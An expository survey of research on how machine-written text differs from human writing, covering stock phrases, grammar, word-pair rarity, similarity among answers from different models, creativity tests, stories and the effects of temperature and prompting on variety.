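A text with a wide vocabulary can still rely on a few favourite phrases, so vocabulary scores don't show whether people use set phrases as much as machines do. If they do, machine text should contain about as many set phrases as comparable human text and spread them about as widely. Researchers have counted phrases in both, and on some counts people use more set phrases than machines. The clearer difference is that models from several companies favour the same phrases.

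### Recurring phrases

Jiang and Hyland (2024), in *Does ChatGPT argue like students?*, compared three-word lexical bundles in 145 argumentative essays by British students and 145 by ChatGPT. Each set contained between 70,000 and 80,000 words. ChatGPT's essays had fewer bundles than the students' essays, so they were less formulaic by this measure.

Jiang and Hyland nevertheless conclude that ChatGPT's bundles are "more rigid and formulaic" because they have a higher type-token ratio. This inference is strange, since a higher ratio means less repetition. If the students used 100 different bundles 1,000 times in all, and ChatGPT used 60 different bundles 400 times, the students' ratio would be 0.10 and ChatGPT's 0.15. The students would have used each bundle ten times on average, and ChatGPT about seven.

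The kinds of bundle used are better evidence of rigidity. Students more often used bundles that express how sure they are or bring the writer into the argument. ChatGPT favoured bundles built around a noun or preposition, which describe things abstractly or guide the reader through the essay. *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy* (Hyland, 2026), which summarises five studies of the same essays, mentions "this essay will" as typical and adds that ChatGPT hardly ever broke off to make a personal remark. The prompts were deliberately simple, so the essays show how one version of ChatGPT writes by default.

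*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* found the opposite in a much larger count. It compares two collections of eight million words, one by people and one by a variety of models, and calculates the share of word sequences in each that are distinct.

| Length of sequence | Machine text | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 16% | 26% |
| Three words | 47% | 66% |
| Four words | 69% | 89% |

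In the machine text, 31% of the four-word sequences repeated an earlier one, compared with 11% in the human text. "One of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the machine text and 870 times in the human text.

Part of this gap may come from subject matter. The machine collection consists of various models' answers to a set of prompts, and answers to the same prompt will share phrases about its topic. But topic can't easily explain why "one of the most" was three times as common.

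The best-documented machine phrase is "testament to". Milička and colleagues found it 222 times per million words in AI Brown, their collection of machine continuations of 500 British texts, and 7 times per million in the matching human collection. The longer "a testament to the" occurred 163 times per million words in the machine text and never in the human text. Base models rarely used the phrase, but instruction-tuned models from several companies did. The team suggests that developers train their models partly on text from other models, so a phrase can pass from one to the next.

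Even at 222 uses per million words, "testament to" occurs only once in about 4,500 words. If answers are 500 words long, at most about one in nine will contain it. Someone who reads a single answer will probably not notice anything, but a teacher who marks ninety essays of that length may see the phrase ten times.

In the machine texts of the team's Czech collection, the most common four-word sequence, *a to je to* ("and that is the"), occurred 346 times per million words. The most common one in the human texts, which means "regardless", occurred 15 times per million. Most of this difference is due to looping by one Gemini model, which produced the bulk of the repeats. Another sequence in the machine top ten is the Czech word for "against" four times in a row, from a single text in which a different Gemini model broke down. The Czech for "it is important to realize", at 71 per million, is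 more like a stock phrase of an AI assistant.

### Simulated family phone calls

A reply that is mostly about everyday talk is better tested on conversation than on essays and published prose. In *AI, be less ‘stereotypical’*, Tantucci and Sparvoli took the first 240 turns of five recorded phone calls in Mandarin between parents and their grown-up children abroad. They gave ChatGPT the transcripts with each speaker's age group and gender, and asked for an alternative set of conversations of the same length.

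ChatGPT's speakers sounded engaged, picking up each other's words and acknowledging what the other had said, as the real speakers did. But their vocabulary was less varied, with a type-token ratio of about 0.20, compared with 0.26 for the real speakers. The study's table of speech acts lists 1,200 human turns and 255 machine turns, although ChatGPT was supposed to write as many turns as it had read. If the machine text was shorter, the measured gap would understate the real one, because shorter texts tend to have higher ratios.

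The researchers also classified every turn in which one speaker tried to get the other to do something.

| Kind of turn | Real calls | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 16 | 2 |
| Telling someone not to do something | 8 | 13 |
| Request for clarification | 6 | 0 |
| Permission | 6 | 2 |
| Recommendation | 5 | 32 |
| Refusal of a request | 3 | 0 |
| Request for reassurance | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 49 |

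Recommendations made up 65% of these turns in the ChatGPT conversations and 11% in the real ones. The real speakers' turns had a perplexity of 5.6, meaning they were as varied as a choice among 5.6 equally common kinds, while ChatGPT's had a perplexity of 2.4.

In the calls ChatGPT wrote, parents tell their children to keep warm and look after their health. When one father advises his daughter to relax more, she says that she understands and will try. In one of the real calls, a mother tells her daughter to write to a relative or friend, and the daughter laughs and says she has no time. Her father replies that a letter takes ten minutes. In an article republished by ZME Science, Tantucci gives another example, a mother who shows concern by asking, "Why in the world are you juggling two jobs?"

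The comparison is somewhat unfair to ChatGPT. The real calls came from five families with their own troubles, while ChatGPT invented all of its calls in response to one request. A person inventing five phone calls between parents and children might also write a good deal about keeping warm, so calls made up by people would be a fairer baseline. The study is still good evidence that the typical conversations ChatGPT writes are less varied than real ones, at least when the prompt doesn't ask for anything unusual.

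### Grammar and genre

Readers can also recognise a writer by grammar. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took 12,000 human texts, including podcasts, news, fiction and academic papers. They gave six models about the first 500 words of each and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared each continuation with what the human author had written next, using 66 features of vocabulary, grammar and rhetoric that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to distinguish kinds of English.

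GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", about twice as often as people did, and passives that don't name who did the action about half as often. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 models showed similar patterns, whereas the base versions were close to human rates. Larger models were not generally closer to human style than smaller ones. A classifier using only 66 features of this kind mistook 4% of the machine texts for human writing.

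Vocabulary was just as distinctive. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. It is unremarkable in a novel, but Reinhart and colleagues point out that it stands out in a newspaper article or a television script, where people hardly ever use it. This supports one of Cohen's objections, that writers vary their style on purpose. The models were given a 500-word sample and told to match it, but they still used their own style in genres where it did not fit.

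Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used Biber's method on 16 models in English and Czech. The method groups features that tend to occur together into a few dimensions, such as how narrative a text is or how conversational rather than informational it is. Human texts also change between beginning and end, so they measured each model's drift in units based on that change.

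Most models made English texts more informational and more explicit about what they refer to. The largest Llama 3.1, a base model, matched human style most closely, and its drift was comparable to the natural change within human texts. Given the opening of a memoir about hope, it continued in much the same plain voice, while GPT-4.5 wrote that real hope is "brave, grounding, life-giving".

The benchmark also tested whether random sampling affects style, and found no systematic difference between temperatures of 0 and 1 in either language. Texts by one model at the two temperatures were often more alike than texts by different models. Among the exceptions was GPT-3.5 in completion mode, which continues a text without chat instructions. It did very well at 1 but came second to last at 0. Changing the instructions, however, made a large difference. When GPT-3.5 received the long system prompt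 that ChatGPT used in 2023, its style was closer to that of later OpenAI models than to its own style under a short prompt.

These results suggest that sampling varies the wording within a style that training has already fixed. Texts sampled at a temperature of 1 may still vary more among themselves, because the results are averages, in which random differences between texts mostly cancel out.

### Word pairs that people seldom use

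All this makes machine text look more regular than human text. Yet many users have complained that chatbots have become harder to follow, and *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, October 2026) suggests that unusual wording may be one reason. The researchers looked for features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading. The examples below come from the models they tested.

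| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" |
| Thing as the subject of a verb that usually needs a person or animal | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "a horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" |

They also measured the distance between related words in a sentence, since a reader has to remember the first until the second arrives. To measure predictability, they used the rate of word pairs that never occur in a large reference collection, and perplexity under a simple model that predicts each word from only the two before it. The references were film subtitles for chat, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange for coding, and Wikipedia for essays.

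The team tested nine leading models (four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5) and five small open models at different stages of training. Each leading model held ten chats with a simulated user, fixed bugs in five software projects while discussing the work, and wrote 70 essays on school assignments. For comparison, the team used 2,934 essays by American school students on the same assignments, all with one of the top two scores.

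All nine leading models used rare word combinations more often than the students, and more often made things the subjects of verbs that usually need a person or animal. Most of them also put related words further apart and used more strings of nouns and, in conversation, more relative clauses without "that". The comparison of word combinations covers only the essays, because in chat and coding the human text served as the reference. The students' count may be too high, because the team did not correct their spelling and a misspelled word creates pairs that occur nowhere else. But school students probably use fewer unusual combinations than professional writers, so a comparison with journalists might come out differently.

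To check that the models used these features even when simpler wording was available, the team machine-translated every sentence into Japanese and back into English, which keeps roughly the same meaning in more ordinary words. Afterward, the text of almost all the leading models had fewer unseen word pairs and lower perplexity. But translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording whoever wrote the original, so the comparison with the students is better evidence that the models' writing is unusual.

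These findings seem to contradict the earlier evidence that machine text has lower surprisal than human text. In those comparisons, larger language models calculated the probabilities from the whole preceding passage. Clark and colleagues open their paper with a parody that contains the phrase "reader-patience budget". A model given only the two preceding words has almost no chance of predicting "budget", but one given several paragraphs about impatient readers might assign it a fairly high probability. Most of the earlier comparisons also used older chatbots. In the new study, the leading models of 2026 combined words in ways that are rare in general English, and did so more than good school essays. It is a separate question whether a reader who has followed the whole conversation finds the next word hard to guess.

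The study did not test readers either. Its claim that the text is harder to understand is based on earlier experiments with sentences of these types.

The small Llama models were closest to the students on the measures of word combinations and verbs. In the Olmo 3 family, the unusual features increased from the base model to the instruction-tuned model to the reasoning model, which resembled the leading models. Newer models are not always worse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and the gap was larger than the margins of error in eight of them.

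### Pressure to be brief

Clark and colleagues suspect that machine text drifts away from the human text it was learned from because developers train models to solve problems within a limited number of tokens, and nobody in this process needs the text to be easy to read. People usually balance their own effort against the listener's. For example, speakers are more likely to include an optional "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. Training with a token limit would favor leaving it out every time.

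The team tested this idea on a small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Its task was to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Three of the four sentence types in training had a shorter and a longer form, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". Either was a correct answer. The reward for a sentence was

*R* = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − λ × (number of tokens)

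where λ sets the cost of each token. Some runs also had a penalty, with strength β, for straying from the original model.

In theory, when the shorter form saves Δ tokens, the best strategy multiplies the odds of choosing it by

exp(λ × Δ / β)

With λ = 0.03, β = 0.04 and one token saved, the odds of the short form roughly double. A model that used it half the time before training would use it 68% of the time afterward. With λ = 0.1, the odds rise twelvefold and the share reaches 92%. If β is 0, only the length of training limits the increase.

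The experiment followed this pattern. With the penalty for straying, the preference for short forms rose gradually with λ. Without it, any penalty per token made the model drop the optional "that" more than 98% of the time. With neither penalty, the share of short forms varied by chance between runs, from 0% to 100%. So reinforcement learning could push the model towards one form even when the reward favoured neither, and the penalty per token determined which form.

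The habit also spread to some sentences outside the training, as the model dropped "that" after "sure" and "so". Only one of four less closely related choices changed. The model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", but only in runs without the penalty for straying.

This shows that pressure for brevity can produce one of the habits found in the leading models, but not that it did so in those models, since developers don't publish enough detail about their training. The Olmo comparison has another possible explanation, because Olmo 3 Think learned from other models' worked answers and may have copied their style. The authors note that training on human ratings tends to reward longer answers, so they attribute the pressure for brevity to training on answers that a computer can check.

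### Rare expressions from existing books

An expression can surprise a reader without being new. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures rare expressions in self-published genre fiction on Amazon. It calculates the share of each book made up of sequences of at least five words that occur in no more than five other volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a web collection of 4.7 trillion tokens.

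One comparison used 200 bestsellers in which Pangram's detector classed more than a quarter of the text as AI, 200 bestsellers in which it found no AI text, and 200 books that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. Rare expressions from existing books covered 41.6% of the text in the AI-heavy bestsellers, 37.2% in the other bestsellers and 19.1% in the literary books. Examples from the AI-heavy books include "The question circled his mind like a vulture" and "puff out my cheeks like a demented chipmunk".

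Few readers will have seen that chipmunk before, so this isn't stock phrasing in the usual sense. Ai2, the research institute whose search tool the team used, describes a similar case in *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026). A prize-winning short story that readers suspected was machine-written included the words "sour tang of fermenting", which resemble a line on a fan-fiction website. According to Ai2, post-training largely stops models from reproducing long passages, but they sometimes still reproduce shorter phrases.

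The gap between the two groups of bestsellers is small but statistically reliable, and it widens to about seven percentage points among the 50 highest earners. The gap between bestsellers without AI text and literary fiction is four times as large, though the literary books are only a loose comparison because they aim at a different market. A defender of AI text could fairly say that popular novelists also reuse a lot of wording.

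The overlap also doesn't prove copying, because two writers can arrive at the same five words independently. Chakrabarty and colleagues caution that a distinctive expression isn't necessarily human-written. If Google Books includes recent self-published novels, some of the matches may be between two machine-written books.

### Surprising words in a recognisable manner

Clark's experiment suggests how a text can become less predictable word by word while its style becomes more uniform. Suppose "the book that the professor wrote" carries about 24 bits of information, an average of 4 bits for each of its six words. Dropping "that" spreads the same information over five words, at 4.8 bits each, so the average word is harder to guess. Now suppose that people choose the shorter form 60% of the time and a model chooses it 98% of the time. The entropy of that choice is 0.97 bits for people and 0.14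 bits for the model. The model's sentences therefore carry more information per word on average, but its choice of form is much easier to predict.

The same goes for more conspicuous habits. A chatbot might write that a meeting is eating the afternoon, that a software update is eating the battery and that rent is eating somebody's plans. The nouns are hard to guess and the sentences share no set phrase, but most readers would recognise the pattern by the third one.

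People who find machine prose strange therefore don't contradict those who find it all the same, because the two groups are judging different properties. An unusual word pair surprises a reader at first but seems like a mannerism once the reader has seen a hundred others like it.

Humans use set phrases too, as the defenders say, so ready-made wording is not peculiar to machines. The British students used more bundles than ChatGPT did, and bestselling novelists whose work shows no trace of AI share more than a third of their text with a handful of other books. Individual writers can also repeat a phrase more often than chatbots repeat theirs. The study of the two eight-million-word collections included an excerpt of about 31,000 words from *The Education of Henry Adams*, an autobiography written in the third person. The excerpt's most frequent three-word sequence, "he could not", occurs 22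 times, or about 710 times per million words, which is three times the rate of "testament to" in AI Brown.

People don't treat "he could not" as a sign of human writing, because different authors favour different phrases. If each of a thousand authors used a favourite phrase 700 times per million words, and no other author used it, each phrase would occur less than once per million words in their combined work. "Testament to" remains common in combined machine text because models from several companies use it.

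## How alike many machine texts are, compared with many human ones

Researchers can count phrases to find that models from several companies favour "testament to", but they can't use counts to find that two stories share a plot, or that a hundred slogans make the same promise in different words. To compare meaning as well as wording, they turn each text into a list of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. They agree that the answers models give to one request are much alike, but disagree about how much of that likeness comes from the shared request, which would make people's answers alike too.

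### Similarity scores and baselines

The lists are called embeddings. A neural network called an embedding model produces them, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One that several of these studies use, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces 384 numbers for each text. One can picture the list as an arrow in space, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

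cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors for two texts point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. Some researchers report cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity, so a higher number means the texts differ more.

Suppose an embedding had only four numbers, for how much a text has to do with time, rivers, theft and phones. (The numbers in a real embedding don't have such tidy meanings.)

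| Text | Time | Rivers | Theft | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Time is a river" | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "Time is a thief" | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A slogan for a phone case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

For the two metaphors, the products add up to 25 and each list has a length of √34, so the similarity is 25/34, or 0.74. Each metaphor has a similarity of 0 to the slogan. The metaphors express different ideas and score 0.74 only because both are about time.

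A score of 0.74 therefore means little without a baseline. One useful baseline is how similar answers to the same request are when they give different ideas, but a better one is how similar human answers to that request are.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known study of similarity among machine texts is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The team collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4 and chose 100 of them for testing. More than 70 models answered each request 50 times, at T = 1 and top-p = 0.9. The paper gives detailed results for 25 of the models.

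For each model and request, the team averaged the similarity of all pairs among the 50 answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Pairs of answers to different requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Answers from different models were also alike, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Alibaba makes both Qwen models, so this match is weak evidence that different companies' models converge.

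Jiang and colleagues then tried min-p at T = 2, a setting meant to add variety. They report that, across all 100 requests, 81% of pairs still scored above 0.7 and 61.2% above 0.8, compared with about 92% and 79% at the ordinary settings. The change reduced the likeness somewhat but left most of it.

The study's best-known figure plots 1,250 answers to one request for a metaphor about time, with 50 answers from each of 25 models. Each point is an answer's embedding reduced to two numbers, and the points form two main groups. Answers in the larger group describe time as a river, and those in the smaller group describe it as a weaver.

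### One river and a long tail

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined these results. They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had Claude Fable 5 note what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The next most common comparisons were a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%), and there were many rarer ones, including trains, glaciers and calligraphers. The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers offered several metaphors to choose from.

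They also obtained the answers that the original team had collected from 43 models. Of these, the river accounted for 90.2%, a thief for 4.5% and weaving for 3.3%. The plot showing two groups was misleading, partly because a two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in an embedding. In the new data, two dimensions captured between 25% and 41% of the variation.

In their correction, Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that the answers are concentrated. Their count suggests even more concentration, with one dominant idea where the original study described two. The long tail also reflects less variety than it seems to, since most of it comes from five models that tend to offer several metaphors in one answer. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. The entropy of those answers corresponds to 1.86 equally common metaphors.

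However, time was an unusually favourable example for the critics. Schaeffer and colleagues tested eleven other topics, including love, food and the internet, and answers about time were among the least varied by most of their measures. The most common idea on each of the twelve topics made up an average of 48% of the answers whose idea Claude could identify.

### How much likeness to expect

Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to different requests as a point of reference, but they caution in the current text of their paper that it is not a matched baseline. For instance, it compares a blurb for an invented religion with an answer about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher for similarity.

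Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They sorted the original team's data by idea in two ways. A program grouped the embeddings into clusters, and separately, Claude read the answers and labelled the main idea of each. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second, so a score of about 0.7 is normal for two different ideas.

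| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, with min-p (Jiang and colleagues) | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, sorted by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, sorted by Claude | 54% | 20% |

The Hivemind pairs passed 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas. Only that excess remains under a stricter baseline. The ratio is rough because the 61% may describe whole sets of answers sorted by their average, as in the study's first test, rather than individual pairs.

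Even the stricter baseline consists of machine answers. If chatbots share a style that makes their different ideas sound alike, the baseline is too high and the measured excess too small. Only human answers to the same requests could settle this, and neither team's analysis included any. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set from crowdworkers but left it out because they suspected that a language model had written most of it.

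People asked to compare time to something might well say "river" a lot too. The comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus, and a hundred people asked to complete "as busy as a ..." would mostly say "bee". Fortier and colleagues' test of base models gives one reason to doubt that human habit explains everything. A base model compared time to many different things after a plain introduction, but mostly to a river when its text began like an assistant's. However, the test compared machine texts only with each other, not with human ones.

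Jiang and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on a threshold. For each request, they took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be one if each model's answers were unlike any other model's, and Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable. So the models' answers overlap a good deal, but one can still partly tell the models apart.

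### Creativity tests taken by people and models

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 language models. In the Alternative Uses Test, participants list creative uses for an object such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they start from a word and write a chain of up to 20 more, each one whatever comes to mind after the last. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible.

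The pair scored each answer's originality, then measured the cosine distance between different people's answers and between different models' answers. For the main comparison they kept seven models, each from a different developer.

| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
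| Chain of words | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated nouns | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

A single model's answer was about as original as a person's, but the models' answers were much more alike than people's were. This is a better comparison than one between essays, because the answers are short lists, in which style matters little. The gap was smaller among one-word answers to the first test (0.708 for models and 0.850 for people). People's answers from earlier studies, given in person before chatbots became common, were about as varied as people's answers in the new sample.

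*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) used a far larger human group, 100,000 people who took the test of unrelated nouns. More than 90% of the lists by GPT-4 Turbo included the word *ocean*. GPT-4 put *microscope* in 70% of its lists and *elephant* in 60%. People's most common word was *car*, in 1.4% of their lists. Two lists by GPT-4 Turbo, picked at random, would both contain *ocean* about four times in five, while two human lists would both contain *car* about once in 5,000 times.

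Any one of the machine's lists may still be excellent, since *ocean* and *microscope* have little to do with each other. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person on this test, though the most creative tenth of the people did better than any model.

The models in these two studies are mostly from 2023 and 2024. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) covers 68 models that 12 developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. The team split the models into nine groups by release date and compared answers from different developers within each group. In the test of alternative uses, the average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. For the 100 Hivemind requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The team recalculated each trend 1,000 times, varying which model represented each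 developer, and both trends were downward every time.

Newer models are therefore no more varied as a group than older ones, and probably less varied. But the team treated each model's whole list of uses as one text and did not control for length. If newer models write longer lists, their lists could score as more alike for that reason alone. The study also collected only one answer per model for each request and had no human comparison group.

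### Stories from Reddit

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared short stories by people and by ten models, using 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where one person posts an idea and others reply with stories about it. For each prompt, they took two human stories of 200 to 300 words, each with at least 100 upvotes. The two had been posted within 15 minutes of each other, so it was unlikely that one writer had influenced the other. Each model then wrote two stories for each prompt.

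D K and Hatzel asked annotators in India and Nigeria which of two candidate stories had a plot closer to that of a third. Two people judged each of the 100 sets, and they agreed 86% of the time. When the third story came from one model and the candidates came from a different model and a person, the annotators picked the machine candidate in 91% of judgments. When a person wrote the third story, the annotators still picked the machine candidate over the human one 73% of the time, but there were only 11 such sets.

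For a larger comparison, GPT-5 summarised each story's themes, actions and outcomes, and a program compared the embeddings of the summaries. The program's choices of the closer story matched the annotators' 82% of the time, almost as often as the annotators matched each other. Over 53,240 sets of stories, it matched a person's story with another person's, rather than a machine's, 30.8% of the time. For most of the larger models, it matched a model's story with another by the same model 80% to 90% of the time.

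Those last two figures aren't quite comparable, because the same model wrote both of its stories, while two different people wrote the human pair. One person who wrote twice from the same prompt might also repeat a plot. This doesn't affect the finding that stories by different models resemble each other more than they resemble a person's.

Simple geometry can explain why a human story might be closer to a machine's than to another human's. If human stories are points scattered in all directions around a centre, each at a distance of 1 from it, then in a space with many dimensions two of them are typically about 1.4 apart. A machine story near the centre would be only about 1 away from each of them, so it would be closer to every human story than most human stories are to one another.

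D K and Hatzel interpret their results similarly, writing that the most advanced models converge on a "mean" narrative. When GPT-5 judged a pool of stories from only people and four leading models, human stories matched each other just 6.8% of the time. With three small versions of OLMo, whose stories were less like human ones, the figure was 50%, which is chance. Chiang's complaint about the average of other writers' choices is closest to the truth here, because the models' plots may lie in the middle of the range that people cover, although the models don't average anything when they pick a word.

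### Book reviews and code

Another way to get a human baseline is to have models write a kind of text that people have already written in large numbers, such as book reviews. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, collected ten Goodreads reviews for each of 742 books and asked models for up to ten reviews of each book. A program rated each review as positive or negative. The table shows the share of books whose reviews averaged above 0.95, where 1 means that all were positive.

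| Reviewer | Books with almost only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, Llama 2 trained further on example answers | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, also trained on human preferences | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The base model was close to the human reviewers, as the calibration argument would predict, and each further kind of training made the reviews more uniformly positive. Two glowing reviews can still differ in everything but sentiment, but a reader could not learn from GPT-4's reviews which books people had disliked. These models are also old, so the results are not a guide to how the chatbots of 2026 review books.

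The same study shows that similarity can be acceptable. For 100 easy problems from programming contests, Wu and colleagues compared 20 correct human solutions with 20 correct ones by GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet. A program that detects copied code found no overlap among the human solutions and a great deal among the machine ones. But the models' attempts were more than twice as likely to be correct as the human ones, and their solutions ran faster and used less memory. Few programmers would give up these advantages for variety, although Wu and colleagues warn that a security flaw in a popular solution would then turn up in many companies' software.

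### What a higher temperature does to likeness

Most of these teams also raised the temperature, and the results depended on the task. It helped most with lists of unrelated nouns. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had GPT-4 write 500 lists at each of three temperatures (0.5, 1 and 1.5). As the temperature rose, the lists repeated the same words less often and scored better, and at 1.5 the average was higher than 72% of the human scores. Random sampling suits this task unusually well because no noun has to fit the one before it.

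In *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), the journal version of their study, Wenger and Kenett also tested temperature. According to Dolan's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (2026), raising it made the answers more varied, but they soon turned into gibberish that no longer met the requirements of tasks such as listing uses for a fork.

Wu and colleagues had the same problem with book reviews. At T = 1.5 without truncation, only 51% of Llama 2 Chat's reviews were coherent enough to keep. They also tried starting at a temperature of 10 and lowering it to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens, hoping that a very random opening would lead to an unusual but sensible review. The reviews still covered a narrower range of topics than the human ones.

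D K and Hatzel tested stories from three versions of OLMo at temperatures from 0.2 to 1. As the temperature rose, the version trained only on example answers became more varied, and the rate at which its two stories matched each other fell from 99% to 77%. The versions that also had preference training or reinforcement learning hardly changed. Top-p made no consistent difference to any of them.

One explanation for this pattern is that temperature acts on one token at a time. A different token changes the answer if the answer is a list of single words, but in a story it usually only rewords the same event, such as the lighthouse keeper finding a letter. *Characterizing LLM scientific concept generation* reports something similar for 2,219 texts by GPT-4.1. Temperature correlated with type-token ratio (0.44) and with the use of words that occur only once (0.52), but much more weakly with the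 density of technical terms (0.20).

Lee and Jeon (2025) separate likeness from token choice more directly in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, a study of stereotypes. They had six models write 30-word stories about Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In five of the six, stories about Black people were more alike than stories about White people, and in five, stories about women were more alike than stories about men. The differences were small but consistent.

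If narrower next-token distributions made some groups' stories more alike, those stories should have lower entropy. Lee and Jeon found no difference in entropy between stories about men and women in any model, and no consistent difference by race. They recorded only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, but the remaining tokens contribute little to most distributions in post-trained models. A model can thus have as many ways to continue each sentence about a woman as about a man and still tell fewer kinds of story about women. This would also explain why, in an earlier study that Lee and Jeon cite, the bias persisted when the researcher changed the temperature. Lee and Jeon did not vary the temperature themselves. They also had no human stories, so their study compares stories about different groups of characters, not machine stories with human ones.

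### Changing the request

Nearly all of these experiments give every model identically worded prompts. Real users phrase their requests differently, so the texts they receive should be more varied than in these tests. It is unclear how much more varied, because Jiang and colleagues found word-for-word overlaps even between answers to paraphrased versions of a request.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new versions of the prompt "Write a metaphor about" a topic. One just added the word "creative", another cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to think of the metaphor that most models would produce and then choose something else. All five made the embeddings of the answers more varied. The poet prompt did best, raising one measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in from 13.8 to 44.8 for all the models' answers together.

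It is less clear that the answers contained more ideas. Claude sorted them by their main idea, and the effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0 with the poet, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the answers that Claude could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest versions. But the share of answers that Claude couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%. Some of those may be original and others merely obscure.

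Wenger and Kenett changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Telling the models to be novel and bold, and promising $200 for the highest score, raised the average distance between their lists of uses from 0.459 to 0.576. That closes about two fifths of the gap to the human figure of 0.738, a larger gain than Wenger and Kenett suggest by calling it slight. Even a prompt for bland and soulless answers raised the distance to 0.492, so part of the effect may come from any unusual instruction.

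Telling models to be different did little to vary their plots. D K and Hatzel had the models write in turn, showed each one all the earlier machine stories for that prompt, and asked for a story as different as possible. The two stories from each model became less alike, but machine stories overall were still much closer to each other than to human ones. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested ways to prompt models out of familiar ideas. The prompts likewise made individual ideas more novel, but different models' ideas stayed alike and leaned strongly towards digital technology.

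Naming a particular writer worked somewhat better. When Wu and colleagues asked for book reviews in the manner of ten named people, the share of books that got almost only positive reviews fell from 82.1% to 58.1% with Llama 2 Chat, but only from 100% to 97.6% with GPT-4.

The most unusual method changes the language in which a model reasons before it answers, without changing the request. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), Xu and Zhang inserted a short opening phrase, such as the Hebrew for "Okay, the user is asking", at the point where the model starts to think, and the model usually continued in that language. A second inserted phrase switched it back to English for the answer. They collected 15 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions at T = 0.6 and used a program to count how many were different in substance.

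| Model | Thinking in English | Thinking in one other language (average of 14) | A different language each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.3 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B (distilled) | 5.7 | 6.9 | 7.8 |

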